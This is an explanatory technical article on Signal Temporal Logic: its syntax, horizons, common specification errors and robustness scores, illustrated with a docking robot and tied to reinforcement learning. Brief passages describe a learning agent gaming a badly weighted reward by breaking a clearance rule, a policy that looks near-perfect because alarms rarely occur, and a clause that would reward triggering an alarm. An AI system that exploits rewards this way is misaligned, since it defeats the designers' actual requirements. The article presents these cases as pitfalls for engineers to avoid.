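# Signal Temporal Logic: how it scores a run, and what its time bounds mean for learning agents

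## Signals, temporal logic and learning agents

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as the speed of a car, the voltage in a circuit, or the distance between a robot and a wall. An STL formula is either true or false for a given record of these quantities. STL also gives the record a score, called robustness, which measures the margin by which it meets or misses the requirement. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check simulations automatically, and engineers have since applied it to analog circuits, robots, control systems and biochemistry. More recently, STL has been used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error. The designer writes the task as a formula and uses the formula's value to train the program.

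An STL formula covers a whole stretch of time, often with a deadline. It does not fit easily with standard learning methods, which score an agent at each moment regardless of how it reached its current state.

### The docking run

A small robot has to reach a charging dock. Its distance to the dock is d, and its clearance, the distance to the nearest obstacle, is c. Within 10 seconds, the robot must be 0.5 m or less from the dock, and it must keep at least 0.3 m of clearance throughout.

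Here is one attempt.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clearance c (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The distance d falls by 0.6 m every second until 8 s and then stays constant. On a graph, the clearance forms a lopsided V with its lowest point at 4 s, when the robot passes close to an obstacle. The attempt succeeds because the distance reaches 0.5 m at 7.5 s, 2.5 s before the deadline, and the clearance never falls below 0.4 m.

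Together d and c form a signal. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković define a signal as a function from a time domain, which is either all the non-negative real numbers or a finite interval, to a set of values. The values can be real numbers, yes-or-no values or a mixture. A run is the signal that one execution of a system produces. The run in the table has a value at every moment from 0 to 10 s, and the table shows six of those moments.

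A computer program, by contrast, usually has a sequence of states with nothing in between. *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, Ničković's doctoral thesis (2008), shows the difference on a NAND gate, a circuit element whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. As a discrete system, the gate is a truth table that yields one output per clock cycle. In a timed description, the output is still 0 or 1, but it changes between 1 and 3 time units after the inputs do. The continuous description has transistors, resistors and voltages, and its values are no longer limited to 0 and 1.

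Any recording is a list of samples, so it can miss what happens between them. Suppose someone logs the docking robot every 3 seconds. The clearances at 0, 3, 6 and 9 s are 2.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4 m. The lowest, 0.8 m, is twice the true minimum. If the requirement had been at least 0.5 m of clearance, a check of the log would have passed a run that failed.

### From order to deadlines

The temporal operators in STL come from program verification. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted to prove things about operating systems and other programs that ideally never halt, for which it makes little sense to define correctness as giving the right answer at the end. He concentrated on proving that something holds at every step of an execution, or that one event always leads to another later, and introduced two operators to express these properties. G p ("always p") is true at a moment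 if p holds then and at every later moment. F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds then or at some later moment. Together, they can express more complex properties, such as G (request → F grant), which means that a grant eventually follows every request.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, also has an "until" operator. The formula p U q is true if q happens at some point and p holds continuously up to then. For the docking robot, "clearance of at least 0.3 m until the distance is at most 0.5 m" would be weaker than the requirement above, because it would allow the robot to back into an obstacle after docking. The English requirement includes the word "throughout" to rule this out.

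LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them. A robot that arrives next week satisfies "eventually within 0.5 m of the dock". Pnueli raised the question of whether a system responds in 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but left it for others. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018), a survey by several of STL's developers, notes that an unbounded wait for a response may upset clients.

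In discrete time, LTL can express a time bound with its "next" operator, as in "q holds two steps from now, or three steps from now". At 100 steps per second, though, a 10-second deadline takes about a thousand such alternatives. This workaround is unavailable in continuous time, which has no next moment.

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which dates from 1990, attaches a time interval to the operator instead. F[a,b] p is true at time t if p holds at some moment between t + a and t + b. The interval is measured from t, which need not be the start of the run. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "always, if there is a problem, then a repair within 5 minutes", where the 5 minutes are counted from each new problem.

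This extra power can make a logic undecidable. If a language over continuous time allows formulas such as "a q follows every p exactly 5 time units later", no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some behaviour could make it true. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger, 1996) avoids this problem by banning intervals that consist of a single point. A formula can still require a q between 4.9 and 5.1 time units later, or within any narrower window that has some width. The resulting fragment, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), is decidable, although the procedure can need memory exponential in the size of the formula. MITL still allows intervals that run to infinity.

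The ban matters little for judging a single recorded run, since one can check the record directly. It matters more for using a computer to check in advance whether a specification contradicts itself.

The choice of which moments count also directly affects learning agents. Bouyer and colleagues describe a system that sits in state a and jumps to state c at time 3.2, and consider the formula "within 2 time units there is a moment from which c eventually follows". Under continuous observation the formula is true, since c lies ahead of every moment up to 2. Under discrete observation the record holds only times 0 and 3.2. Their "eventually" covers only moments after the present one, so the first candidate is 3.2, which is outside the window, and the formula is false for the same run.

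### Inequalities, and checking one run at a time

In all of these logics the basic facts are propositions such as "request" or "repair", but a robot's sensors deliver numbers. STL handles numbers with predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the current values of a signal, written as inequalities. In the docking run, the predicate d ≤ 0.5 is false until 7.5 s and true from then on, while c ≥ 0.3 is true the whole time. Each inequality turns a real-valued signal into a yes-or-no signal, and the timed operators work on those as before. Bartocci and colleagues attribute part of STL's popularity to how simply it combines dense time with numerical predicates.

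Maler and Ničković give an example from electronics. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, x must also settle, which means that within 600 time units it must begin a stretch of at least 300 units in which its absolute value stays below 1. The settling requirement is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1), with the G operator nested inside F.

Circuits like these explain why STL took the form it did. Formal verification tries to prove that every possible behaviour of a system meets the specification, which is usually infeasible for all but simple continuous systems. Monitoring checks a single behaviour. Ničković points out that a monitor needs no model of the system, which helps when even a transistor comes from a closed library containing hundreds of equations. His thesis lists simulation times between 2.3 and 336 hours for a handful of circuits,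 so a monitor that runs alongside the simulator and stops it once the verdict is certain can save days. The 2004 version of STL allowed only operators with finite intervals, which suited recordings that end.

Monitoring can't guarantee future behavior, because even a thousand good runs don't prove that the next one will be good. Training an agent with STL has the same limitation. The method works on systems that nobody can model, but the evidence it provides is a satisfaction rate, which is the share of the agent's runs that satisfy the formula.

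### States, actions and rewards

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state, a list of numbers that describes its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every state. For the docking robot, the state might contain d, c and the robot's speed, and each action might be a motor command, sent ten times a second.

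Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a run. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward at 7.5 s is multiplied by about 0.47 in the return from the start of the run. Training runs in episodes. In *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024), for instance, an episode lasts a set number of steps, and then the state returns to the start. A natural episode for the docking robot is 10 s, or 100 steps.

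None of this requires equations of motion, though where good equations exist, engineers can use optimisation to compute a controller from an STL formula. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) turn to learning because many modern autonomous systems lack an accurate and complete model. Since an agent observes the world only at its decision steps, they define the truth of a formula over a sequence of time-stamped observations instead of a continuous signal. The logic then uses only what the agent can observe, but as in the 3-second log, a dip in clearance between two observations doesn't affect whether the formula is true.

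One reason to use a formula is that a hand-written reward can favor breaking the rule. Suppose an engineer writes a docking reward that subtracts the distance d each second, and also subtracts a penalty w if the clearance is below 0.3 m. Without discounting, the docking run scores −21.2. A shortcut that brings the robot to 0.2 m in 5 s instead of 8, but takes it too close to the obstacle for one second, scores −14 − w. For any w below 7.2, the agent does better by breaking the rule, a trade-off that nobody who wrote the English requirement had in mind. A much larger w fixes this case, but with noise it may teach the robot to avoid the gap altogether. Hand-written rewards go wrong in other ways too.

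The formula has no w. Its constants, 0.5 m, 0.3 m and 10 s, come straight from the requirement, and an engineer can check them by measuring distance and time. This advantage grows with the complexity of the task. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) considers ground vehicles and spacecraft that must visit several goals in order while avoiding obstacles, where a hand-made sum of bonuses and penalties soon becomes hard to reason about. Someone still has to convert the formula into rewards, and that step can bring back some of the tuning. For example, the reward that Jagabathula and colleagues derive from their formulas contains scaling gains for the user to set.

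The harder problem is that most learning algorithms assume the Markov property. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that under this assumption, the outcome of an action depends only on the current state, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The reward for an action must also depend only on the current state. Bozkurt and colleagues note that when rewards meet this condition, a policy without memory is sufficient and off-the-shelf algorithms can learn it.

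STL formulas generally break the condition. At 9 s the docking robot is 0.2 m from the dock with 1.4 m of clearance. A second robot could have the same readings at 9 s but have passed the obstacle at a distance of only 0.1 m five seconds earlier. Any reward computed only from d and c at 9 s is the same for both robots, even though the first can still satisfy the requirement and the second has already failed. Such a reward also cannot distinguish a robot that first comes within 0.5 m of the dock at 9 s from one that does so at 12 s, because the readings do not include the time.

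The formula's value depends on past states as well as the current one, which is called history dependence. The usual fix is state augmentation, which adds memory to what the agent observes, such as past states, flags or clocks. For the docking task, a clock and one flag for "clearance already broken" would supply much of the memory needed. The most direct general method is to store every state in the formula's window. At ten steps a second, a 10-second window requires about 100 past states, and a 10-minute window about 6,000.

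## Writing a requirement as an STL formula

To write the docking requirement in STL, an engineer starts with the measurements, because the signal has to include everything the formula mentions. Docking needs only d and c, but a rule about stopping for an alarm would also need the robot's speed v and a yes-or-no value for whether the alarm is on.

The engineer next writes the predicates, which for docking are d ≤ 0.5 and c ≥ 0.3. This step requires replacing vague words with numbers. "Stopped" can't be v = 0, because a real speed sensor almost never reads exactly zero, so the engineer has to choose a threshold such as v ≤ 0.02 m/s.

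The Boolean connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies) join the predicates, but the result still describes only a single moment. Time comes in last, with the temporal operators and their intervals:

F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) ∧ G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3)

The placement of the operators matters. The formula F[0,10] ((d ≤ 0.5) ∧ (c ≥ 0.3)) has the same predicates and the same 10 seconds, but it holds if the robot is both docked and clear at just one moment. A robot that scraped along a wall for 7 seconds on its way to the dock would satisfy it.

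### Grammar and truth conditions

Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, build every formula from five pieces:

φ ::= true | x ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas already built with these rules, so formulas can nest to any depth. In the predicate x ≥ 0, x can be a quantity calculated from the measurements beforehand. For example, d ≤ 0.5 can be written as x ≥ 0 with x = 0.5 − d. The interval's bounds satisfy 0 ≤ a < b, and some definitions, including this one, also allow b to be infinite.

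A formula is true or false at a particular moment t of a particular run:

- true holds at every moment.
- x ≥ 0 holds at t if the value of x at t is at least 0.
- ¬φ holds at t if φ does not hold at t.
- φ ∧ ψ holds at t if φ and ψ both hold at t.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at t if ψ holds at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ holds at every moment from t to t′, both ends included.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. Only the clause for U refers to later times, and it requires φ to hold from t onwards, not just from t + a. So (c ≥ 0.3) U[5,10] (d ≤ 0.5) requires the clearance c to be at least 0.3 from the start of the run, even though the interval begins at 5.

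The other operators are abbreviations. φ ∨ ψ stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ. "Eventually" is an until whose first condition is trivial:

F[a,b] φ = true U[a,b] φ

Since true holds everywhere, the second half of the until clause is never an obstacle. What remains is the first half, the timed "eventually" familiar from MTL. "Always" is the absence of a counterexample:

G[a,b] φ = ¬F[a,b] ¬φ

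If no moment in the window violates φ, then φ holds at every moment in the window.

Intervals are measured from the moment of evaluation, so a formula's value can change during a run. On the docking run, F[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) is false at time 0, because the window is 0 to 5 s and the robot is still 2 m away at 5 s. At 2.5 s the window is 2.5 to 7.5 s, which just includes the arrival, so the formula is true then and at every later moment. A formula therefore turns a run into a new yes-or-no signal. Donzé and colleagues describe monitoring as a calculation that starts from the predicates and produces such a signal for each larger subformula in turn. When one temporal operator is inside another, the outer operator takes the inner one's signal as its input.

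### Four common requirements

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reach the dock in time | F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) |
| Stay safe | G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) |
| Respond to an alarm | G[0,60] (alarm → F[0,5] stopped) |
| Reach the dock and stay | F[0,10] G[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) |

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes the form of the response formula as a common way to express a timed causal relation between two signals. The G applies the requirement to every moment of the first minute. Whenever the alarm is on during that minute, the robot must be at a standstill within 5 seconds.

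An alarm that stays on from 10 s to 30 s starts a new 5-second window at every moment in between, so a robot that stops once at 12 s and then never stops again violates the formula. An engineer who wants one reaction per alarm can replace "alarm" with its rising edge, the instant it switches on. Maler and Ničković do this with the trigger in their settling requirement. A single instant of standstill within each window is enough to satisfy the formula. If the robot should remain stopped for 10 seconds, the right-hand side must be F[0,5] G[0,10] stopped.

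Nesting G inside F gives the reach-and-stay pattern. F[0,10] G[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) is true if, at some moment in the first 10 seconds, the robot starts a 5-second stay at the dock. Swapping the operators gives G[0,10] F[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5), which is true if, at every moment in the first 10 seconds, the robot is at the dock or will be there within 5 seconds.

If the docking robot stays where it is until 15 s, it satisfies the reach-and-stay formula, because it is within 0.5 m from 7.5 to 12.5 s. It fails the swapped formula, because at time 0 its arrival is still 7.5 seconds away. A patrol robot that starts at the dock and visits it for one second out of every four satisfies the swapped formula but fails reach-and-stay, because no visit lasts 5 seconds. So neither formula implies the other. The time bounds break an implication that people who know LTL may expect. In LTL, F G p implies G F p, because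 if p holds forever from some point on, then at every moment p will hold at some later time.

### How much of a run a formula needs

The reach-and-stay example needed 15 seconds of signal, although neither of its intervals is longer than 10. The length of signal that settles a formula's value is its horizon. Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, define it for signals in discrete steps. It is the smallest number n such that, if two signals agree from step t to step t + n, the formula has the same truth value at t on both. They also give a rule for calculating it from the formula alone:

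- A predicate has horizon 0.
- ¬φ has the same horizon as φ.
- φ ∧ ψ has the larger of the two horizons.
- φ U[a,b] ψ has b plus the larger of the two horizons.

F and G are abbreviations for formulas with U, so each adds its upper bound b to the horizon of the formula it contains. Lower bounds don't affect the horizon. The docking formula joins two parts with horizon 10 s, so its horizon is also 10 s. In the response formula, F[0,5] stopped has horizon 5 s, the implication takes the larger of its two sides' horizons, 0 and 5 s, and G[0,60] adds 60 s, giving 65 s. The reach-and-stay formula has horizon 5 + 10 = 15 s. An example from Farahani and colleagues, G[0,4] F[3,6] π, where π is a predicate, has horizon 4 + 6 = 10.

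The rule gives an upper bound on the recording time needed. For the conjunction of F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) and F[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5), it gives 10 s, but 5 s is enough because any run that meets the 5 s deadline also meets the 10 s one. Such an overestimate wastes some recording time but does no other harm.

Recording too little is worse. The docking run ends at 10 s, so it shows only the first 2.5 seconds of the robot's stay. For such cases, Bartocci and colleagues treat "eventually" as false if nothing has fulfilled it by the end of the signal, and "always" as true if nothing has violated it. With this convention the docking run satisfies F[0,10] G[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5), and so would a run in which the robot reached the dock a hundredth of a second before the recording stopped. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires every run to be at least as long as the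 horizon, which prevents this. An agent training on reach-and-stay therefore needs episodes of at least 15 s, and one training on the response formula needs at least 65 s.

Different parts of a formula can depend on different stretches of the run. Deshmukh and colleagues calculate the stretch for each subformula by working from the outermost operator inwards. For the response formula, the alarm matters from 0 to 60 s, so an alarm that goes off at 62 s has no effect on the result. The robot's speed matters from 0 to 65 s.

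A run's verdict can also be settled well before the horizon. If the alarm is on at 12 s and the robot has not stopped by 17 s, the run has failed regardless of what happens later. Deshmukh and colleagues used a monitor to abort simulations at such points, which saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. Running the monitor added less than 1%.

### Common errors

People are not good at spotting a wrong formula by reading it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of STL constraints for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid, and asked whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and let it finish its task. Accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Participants tended to approve the specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. The group mixed people with and without a background in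 formal methods, and familiarity affected the results, so we can't infer much about specialists from the average. Still, it is safer to evaluate a new formula on a few invented runs, some good and some bad, than to trust a careful reading. The patrol robot's run above is one example.

**Reading intervals as clock time.** The interval of a nested operator counts from the moment the operator is evaluated. In G[0,60] (alarm → F[0,65] stopped), the 65 seconds therefore start at the alarm, and if it goes off at 10 s, the robot can keep driving until 75 s. An engineer might write this formula after reasoning that the last relevant alarm comes at 60 s, so the robot must have stopped by 65 s. The mistake is easy to make because the outermost operators do count from time 0. The horizon rule helps to catch it, since the formula's horizon is 125 s and the engineer expected 65 s. If the requirement does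 contain a clock deadline, the engineer can add a clock T to the signal and write F[0,65] (stopped ∧ T ≤ 65) on the right-hand side.

Errors in the numbers also need a separate check when software does the translating. *ReasonSTL* (2026), which translates English into STL, uses two scores. The first masks the predicates, time bounds and thresholds and compares only the arrangement of operators. The second requires the whole formula to match a reference, within a small numerical tolerance. Swapping F and G would fail both tests, while writing F[0,65] for F[0,5] would pass the first and fail the second.

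**Implications whose condition never occurs.** The formula φ → ψ is true whenever φ is false, so a run without an alarm satisfies the response formula whatever the robot does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls this antecedent failure and detects it with a second formula asserting that the condition never occurs, here G[0,60] ¬alarm. A run that satisfies this second formula provides no evidence about how the robot responds to an alarm.

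In training, this can make a useless policy look excellent. If the alarm goes off in 2% of episodes, a policy that ignores it has a satisfaction rate of at least 98%. The engineer can count only the episodes in which the alarm sounded, or have the simulator sound it in every episode. Adding "∧ F[0,60] alarm" to the formula is riskier, because if the robot can set off the alarm, for example by driving too close to a wall, the new clause rewards it for doing so.

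**Different versions of until.** Suppose the engineer writes "the robot is away from the dock until it arrives" as (d > 0.5) U[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5). Under Donzé and colleagues' definition, no run can satisfy this formula, because the first condition must hold up to and including the moment t′ when the second one does, and d can't be both above 0.5 and at most 0.5. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, require the first condition to hold from t up to but not including t′. Maler and Ničković also exclude t. Under either of these two definitions, the docking run satisfies the formula with t′ at 7.5 s.

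The definition of until can vary even within a single publication. Bartocci and colleagues include both ends of the interval over which the first condition must hold when they define until for LTL, but exclude both when they define it for STL. They warn in a footnote that variants differ. The choice rarely matters for (c ≥ 0.3) U[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5), because the robot can be clear and docked at once. It matters when the two conditions can't both hold at once, and the engineer then has to look up which definition the software uses.

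STL has no "next" operator like LTL's, so "brake at the next step" has to become something like "brake within 0.1 s". If the software checks the signal only at its samples, a very short interval may contain none of them. At ten samples a second, for example, the window from 0.02 to 0.08 s after any sample is empty, so F[0.02,0.08] p is false and G[0.02,0.08] p is true at every sample, regardless of p.

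Many papers on control and learning avoid the problem by defining STL over numbered steps, so their time bounds are numbers of steps. Doubling the control rate from 10 to 20 steps a second without changing a 100-step deadline gives the robot 5 seconds instead of 10. Wang and colleagues also exclude the upper endpoint from their intervals, so F[0,100) covers steps 0 to 99, and at 10 steps a second the last step falls at 9.9 seconds.

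### What STL cannot express

Some requirements limit the total time for which a condition holds. Suppose the robot may spend no more than 2 of its 10 seconds with its clearance c below 0.5 m. The STL formula G[0,8] F[0,2] (c ≥ 0.5) limits each separate stretch below 0.5 m to 2 seconds, but it doesn't limit their total. A robot that comes too close six times, for 1.5 seconds each time with brief gaps in between, satisfies the formula even though it spends 9 of the 10 seconds too close.

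*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator, C, for the total time a formula holds. Given an interval I and a threshold τ, C applied to φ is true if φ holds for a total of at least τ within I. Because C sets a minimum, a maximum on φ has to be written as a minimum on its negation. For example, allowing the docking robot to be too close for at most 2 seconds of a 10-second window is the same as requiring c ≥ 0.5 for at least 8 seconds. The robot is below 0.5 m only from 3.75 to 4.5 s, so c ≥ 0.5 holds for 9.25 seconds and the run passes. The paper's main example comes from an electrical standard, IEEE 1547-2018, which allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any one-minute window.

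They state that no STL formula can express such totals. This is slightly too strong for sampled signals if the logic allows single-step intervals, because a formula could list every possible combination of steps. But for "at least 10 of these 21 steps", it would have to list 352,716 combinations, so the new operator is necessary in practice.

STL also cannot refer back to the value a signal had when some earlier condition held. For example, it cannot express "After an alarm, clearance never falls more than 0.2 m below what it was when the alarm began." Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the same obstacle for oscillations, where a formula has to compare a peak with an earlier value. They discuss an extension, STL*, that can freeze a signal's value at a chosen instant and use it later. Ordinary STL is enough if the earlier instant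 is always a fixed time ago. For instance, the engineer can add the change in clearance over the last second to the signal as another quantity and write a predicate on it.

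## Computing the robustness of a run

The docking run meets its requirement, but it passes the obstacle with only 0.1 m to spare. A run that kept two metres of clearance would get the same verdict, "true". Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate the same problem with two signals that both obey the rule "if the value falls below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One of them only just obeys it, and a little added noise makes it break the rule. The robustness of a run, ρ, is a number that distinguishes such cases. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin.

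### The rules

ρ(φ, w, t) is the robustness of the formula φ on the run w at time t. Donzé and colleagues define it with one rule for each way of building a formula:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| true | +∞ |
| x ≥ 0 | x(t) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, w, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, w, t) and ρ(ψ, w, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, w, t) and ρ(ψ, w, t) |
| F[a,b] φ | sup of ρ(φ, w, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
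| G[a,b] φ | inf of ρ(φ, w, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | sup, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of min{ρ(ψ, w, t′), inf of ρ(φ, w, t″) for t″ from t to t′} |

For the moment, sup can be read as "largest value" and inf as "smallest value".

The robustness of the predicate d ≤ 0.5 is 0.5 − d, which is 0.3 at 0.2 m from the dock and −1.5 at 2 m. The operators combine the robustness values of their parts. An "and" takes the lower of its two parts' values, and an "or" takes the higher. F takes the highest value in its time window, and G takes the lowest. For φ U ψ, each moment t′ in the window is a candidate for when ψ comes true. The value for t′ is the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ up to t′, and the robustness of φ U ψ is the highest of these values.

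These rules are the truth conditions from the previous section with numbers in place of true and false. "At some moment" becomes sup, and "at every moment" becomes inf. Donzé and colleagues point out that the same rules would compute the ordinary truth value if the predicates returned true and false instead of margins, with false less than true.

The robustness of an implication φ → ψ is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ), which follows from the rules for negation and "or". Some conditions, such as whether an alarm is on, have no margin. Bartocci and colleagues give them a robustness of +∞ when true and −∞ when false. In the response formula G[0,60] (alarm → F[0,5] stopped), the implication therefore has robustness +∞ when the alarm is off, and the robustness of F[0,5] stopped when the alarm is on. A run without an alarm scores +∞, but if "stopped" means v ≤ 0.02 m/s, a run with an alarm can't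 score above 0.02, because the speed can't fall below zero.

### Why sup and inf

A window with finitely many samples has a largest value, but a window in continuous time may not. For example, the docking margin 0.5 − d climbs steadily and reaches 0.3 at 8 s. In the window [0,8), which excludes 8 s, the margin gets arbitrarily close to 0.3 but never reaches it, so it has no maximum. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no value exceeds, here 0.3. The infimum (inf) is the largest number that no value falls below. A signal that jumps can also lack a maximum or minimum, even when the window includes both its ends. For continuous signals and closed windows, as in the docking formula, sup and inf are the maximum and minimum.

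Fainekos and Pappas also define the supremum over an empty window as −∞ and the infimum as +∞. This agrees with the truth values of F and G over a window without samples.

### The docking run

The margins of the two docking predicates are:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − d (m) | −4.5 | −3.3 | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c − 0.3 (m) | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

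F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5) takes the highest value in the upper row, 0.3. G[0,10] (c ≥ 0.3) takes the lowest value in the lower row, 0.1. Both values also hold for the continuous run, because both margins follow straight lines between these times. The conjunction takes the smaller of these two values, so the docking formula has robustness 0.1.

To score the misplaced version from the previous section, F[0,10] ((d ≤ 0.5) ∧ (c ≥ 0.3)), we take the smaller of the two margins at each moment, then the largest of those values. The largest occurs at 8 s, where the margins are 0.3 and 0.9, so the score is 0.3 and the close pass at 4 s does not affect it.

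For (c ≥ 0.3) U[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5), the candidate t′ = 6 s scores −0.9, because the docking margin is −0.9 and the worst clearance margin so far is 0.1. At 7.6 s the docking margin is 0.06, so that candidate scores 0.06. From about 7.7 s the docking margin exceeds 0.1, so every later candidate scores 0.1, the clearance margin from 4 s. The until formula therefore also has robustness 0.1. If the robot backed to within 0.1 m of a wall at 9 s, the robustness of the conjunction would drop to −0.2, while that of the until formula would stay at 0.1, because the candidate at 8 s comes before the robot nears the wall.

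Robustness, like truth, is a signal, and in a nested formula the outer operator takes the inner formula's robustness signal as its input. On the docking run, F[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) has robustness −1.5 at time 0, which is the margin at 5 s. Its robustness rises to 0 at 2.5 s and to 0.3 at 3 s. If the robot stays at the dock until 15 s, G[0,10] F[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) has robustness −1.5, the lowest of these values, and the reach-and-stay formula F[0,10] G[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) has robustness 0.3.

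### The sign theorem, and the exception at zero

Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about ρ. One is that w satisfies φ at t if ρ(φ, w, t) is positive and violates φ at t if it is negative.

The proof, by induction on the structure of the formula, checks the claim for predicates and then shows that each rule preserves it. For a predicate x ≥ 0, the claim holds because the robustness is x itself. Negation flips both the sign of the robustness and the truth of the formula. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values. If that is positive, both values are, so both parts hold. If it is negative, at least one part fails. For F, a positive supremum means that the formula inside has positive robustness at some moment in the window, so it holds there. A negative supremum means that its robustness is negative throughout the window, so it never holds there. G works the same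 way with positive and negative reversed, and U combines the arguments for F, G and "and".

A formula with robustness 0 can be true or false. On the docking run, the robot reaches 0.5 m at exactly 7.5 s, so F[0,7.5] (d ≤ 0.5) is true with robustness 0. F[0,7.5) (d ≤ 0.5), which leaves out the last instant, also has robustness 0 but is false. The same ambiguity arises with a single predicate. At x = 0, x ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness 0. Fainekos and Pappas explain that a distance to the boundary doesn't record which side the boundary itself belongs to.

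Papers differ on how to treat ρ = 0. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) treats it as inconclusive. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) defines satisfaction as ρ ≥ 0, which removes the exception. But if that definition is applied to every formula, a formula and its negation both count as satisfied when ρ = 0. For noisy physical measurements, it is safer to count zero as a failure because it leaves no margin for error.

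### Runs that stay close

The other theorem concerns the size of ρ. If w satisfies φ at t, and another run w′ over the same period differs from w by less than ρ(φ, w, t) at every moment, then w′ also satisfies φ at t.

For the docking run, this means that any run whose d and c both stay less than 0.1 m from the original values also meets the requirement. A larger margin would not guarantee this. For example, a run with 0.11 m less clearance at 4 s has only 0.29 m and fails. Fainekos and Pappas describe how this helps with testing. If disturbances can push a system at most δ away from its nominal run, and the nominal run has robustness above δ, then every disturbed run also satisfies the formula. One simulation is therefore enough to verify infinitely many disturbed runs, provided that the bound δ is correct.

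The proof uses induction again to show something slightly stronger, that if two runs never differ by more than δ, their robustness values for any formula differ by at most δ. This holds for predicates because their robustness is the signal. Negation only changes the sign of each value, so the size of the difference stays the same. If no number in a collection changes by more than δ, neither does its min, max, inf or sup. So every rule preserves the bound. If w has robustness above δ, then w′ has robustness above 0 and satisfies the formula by the sign theorem. The same argument applied to ¬φ shows that a run with robustness −0.2 still fails after any change smaller than 0.2.

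In this version each predicate compares a signal directly with zero. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of induction for predicates that are functions of the system's state. It proves that if each function is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most some constant L times the change in the state, then ρ is Lipschitz with the same constant, so the safe distance is ρ/L. If an engineer writes the clearance predicate in centimetres, as 100c − 30 ≥ 0, its robustness on the docking run is 10 instead of 0.1, but L is 100, so the safe distance is still 0.1 m.

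The theorem doesn't cover runs that differ by more than ρ, but many of them also satisfy the formula. For example, suppose a robot waits for one second and then repeats the docking run exactly. Its distance to the dock differs from the original by 0.6 m for most of the run, far more than 0.1, yet it docks in time and keeps the same minimum clearance. ρ measures margins in the signal's values and is sometimes called space robustness. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) contrasts it with temporal robustness, which measures tolerance to delays.

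### The computed value and the true distance

The margin can also be defined without the rules. If w satisfies the formula, the margin is the distance from w to the nearest run that violates it, where the distance between two runs is their largest difference at any moment. If w violates the formula, the margin is minus the distance to the nearest run that satisfies it. Fainekos and Pappas call this signed distance the robustness degree, and they call the number computed by the rules the robustness estimate. Other publications, including the survey by Bartocci and colleagues, use "robustness degree" for the computed number. Here ρ is always the computed number.

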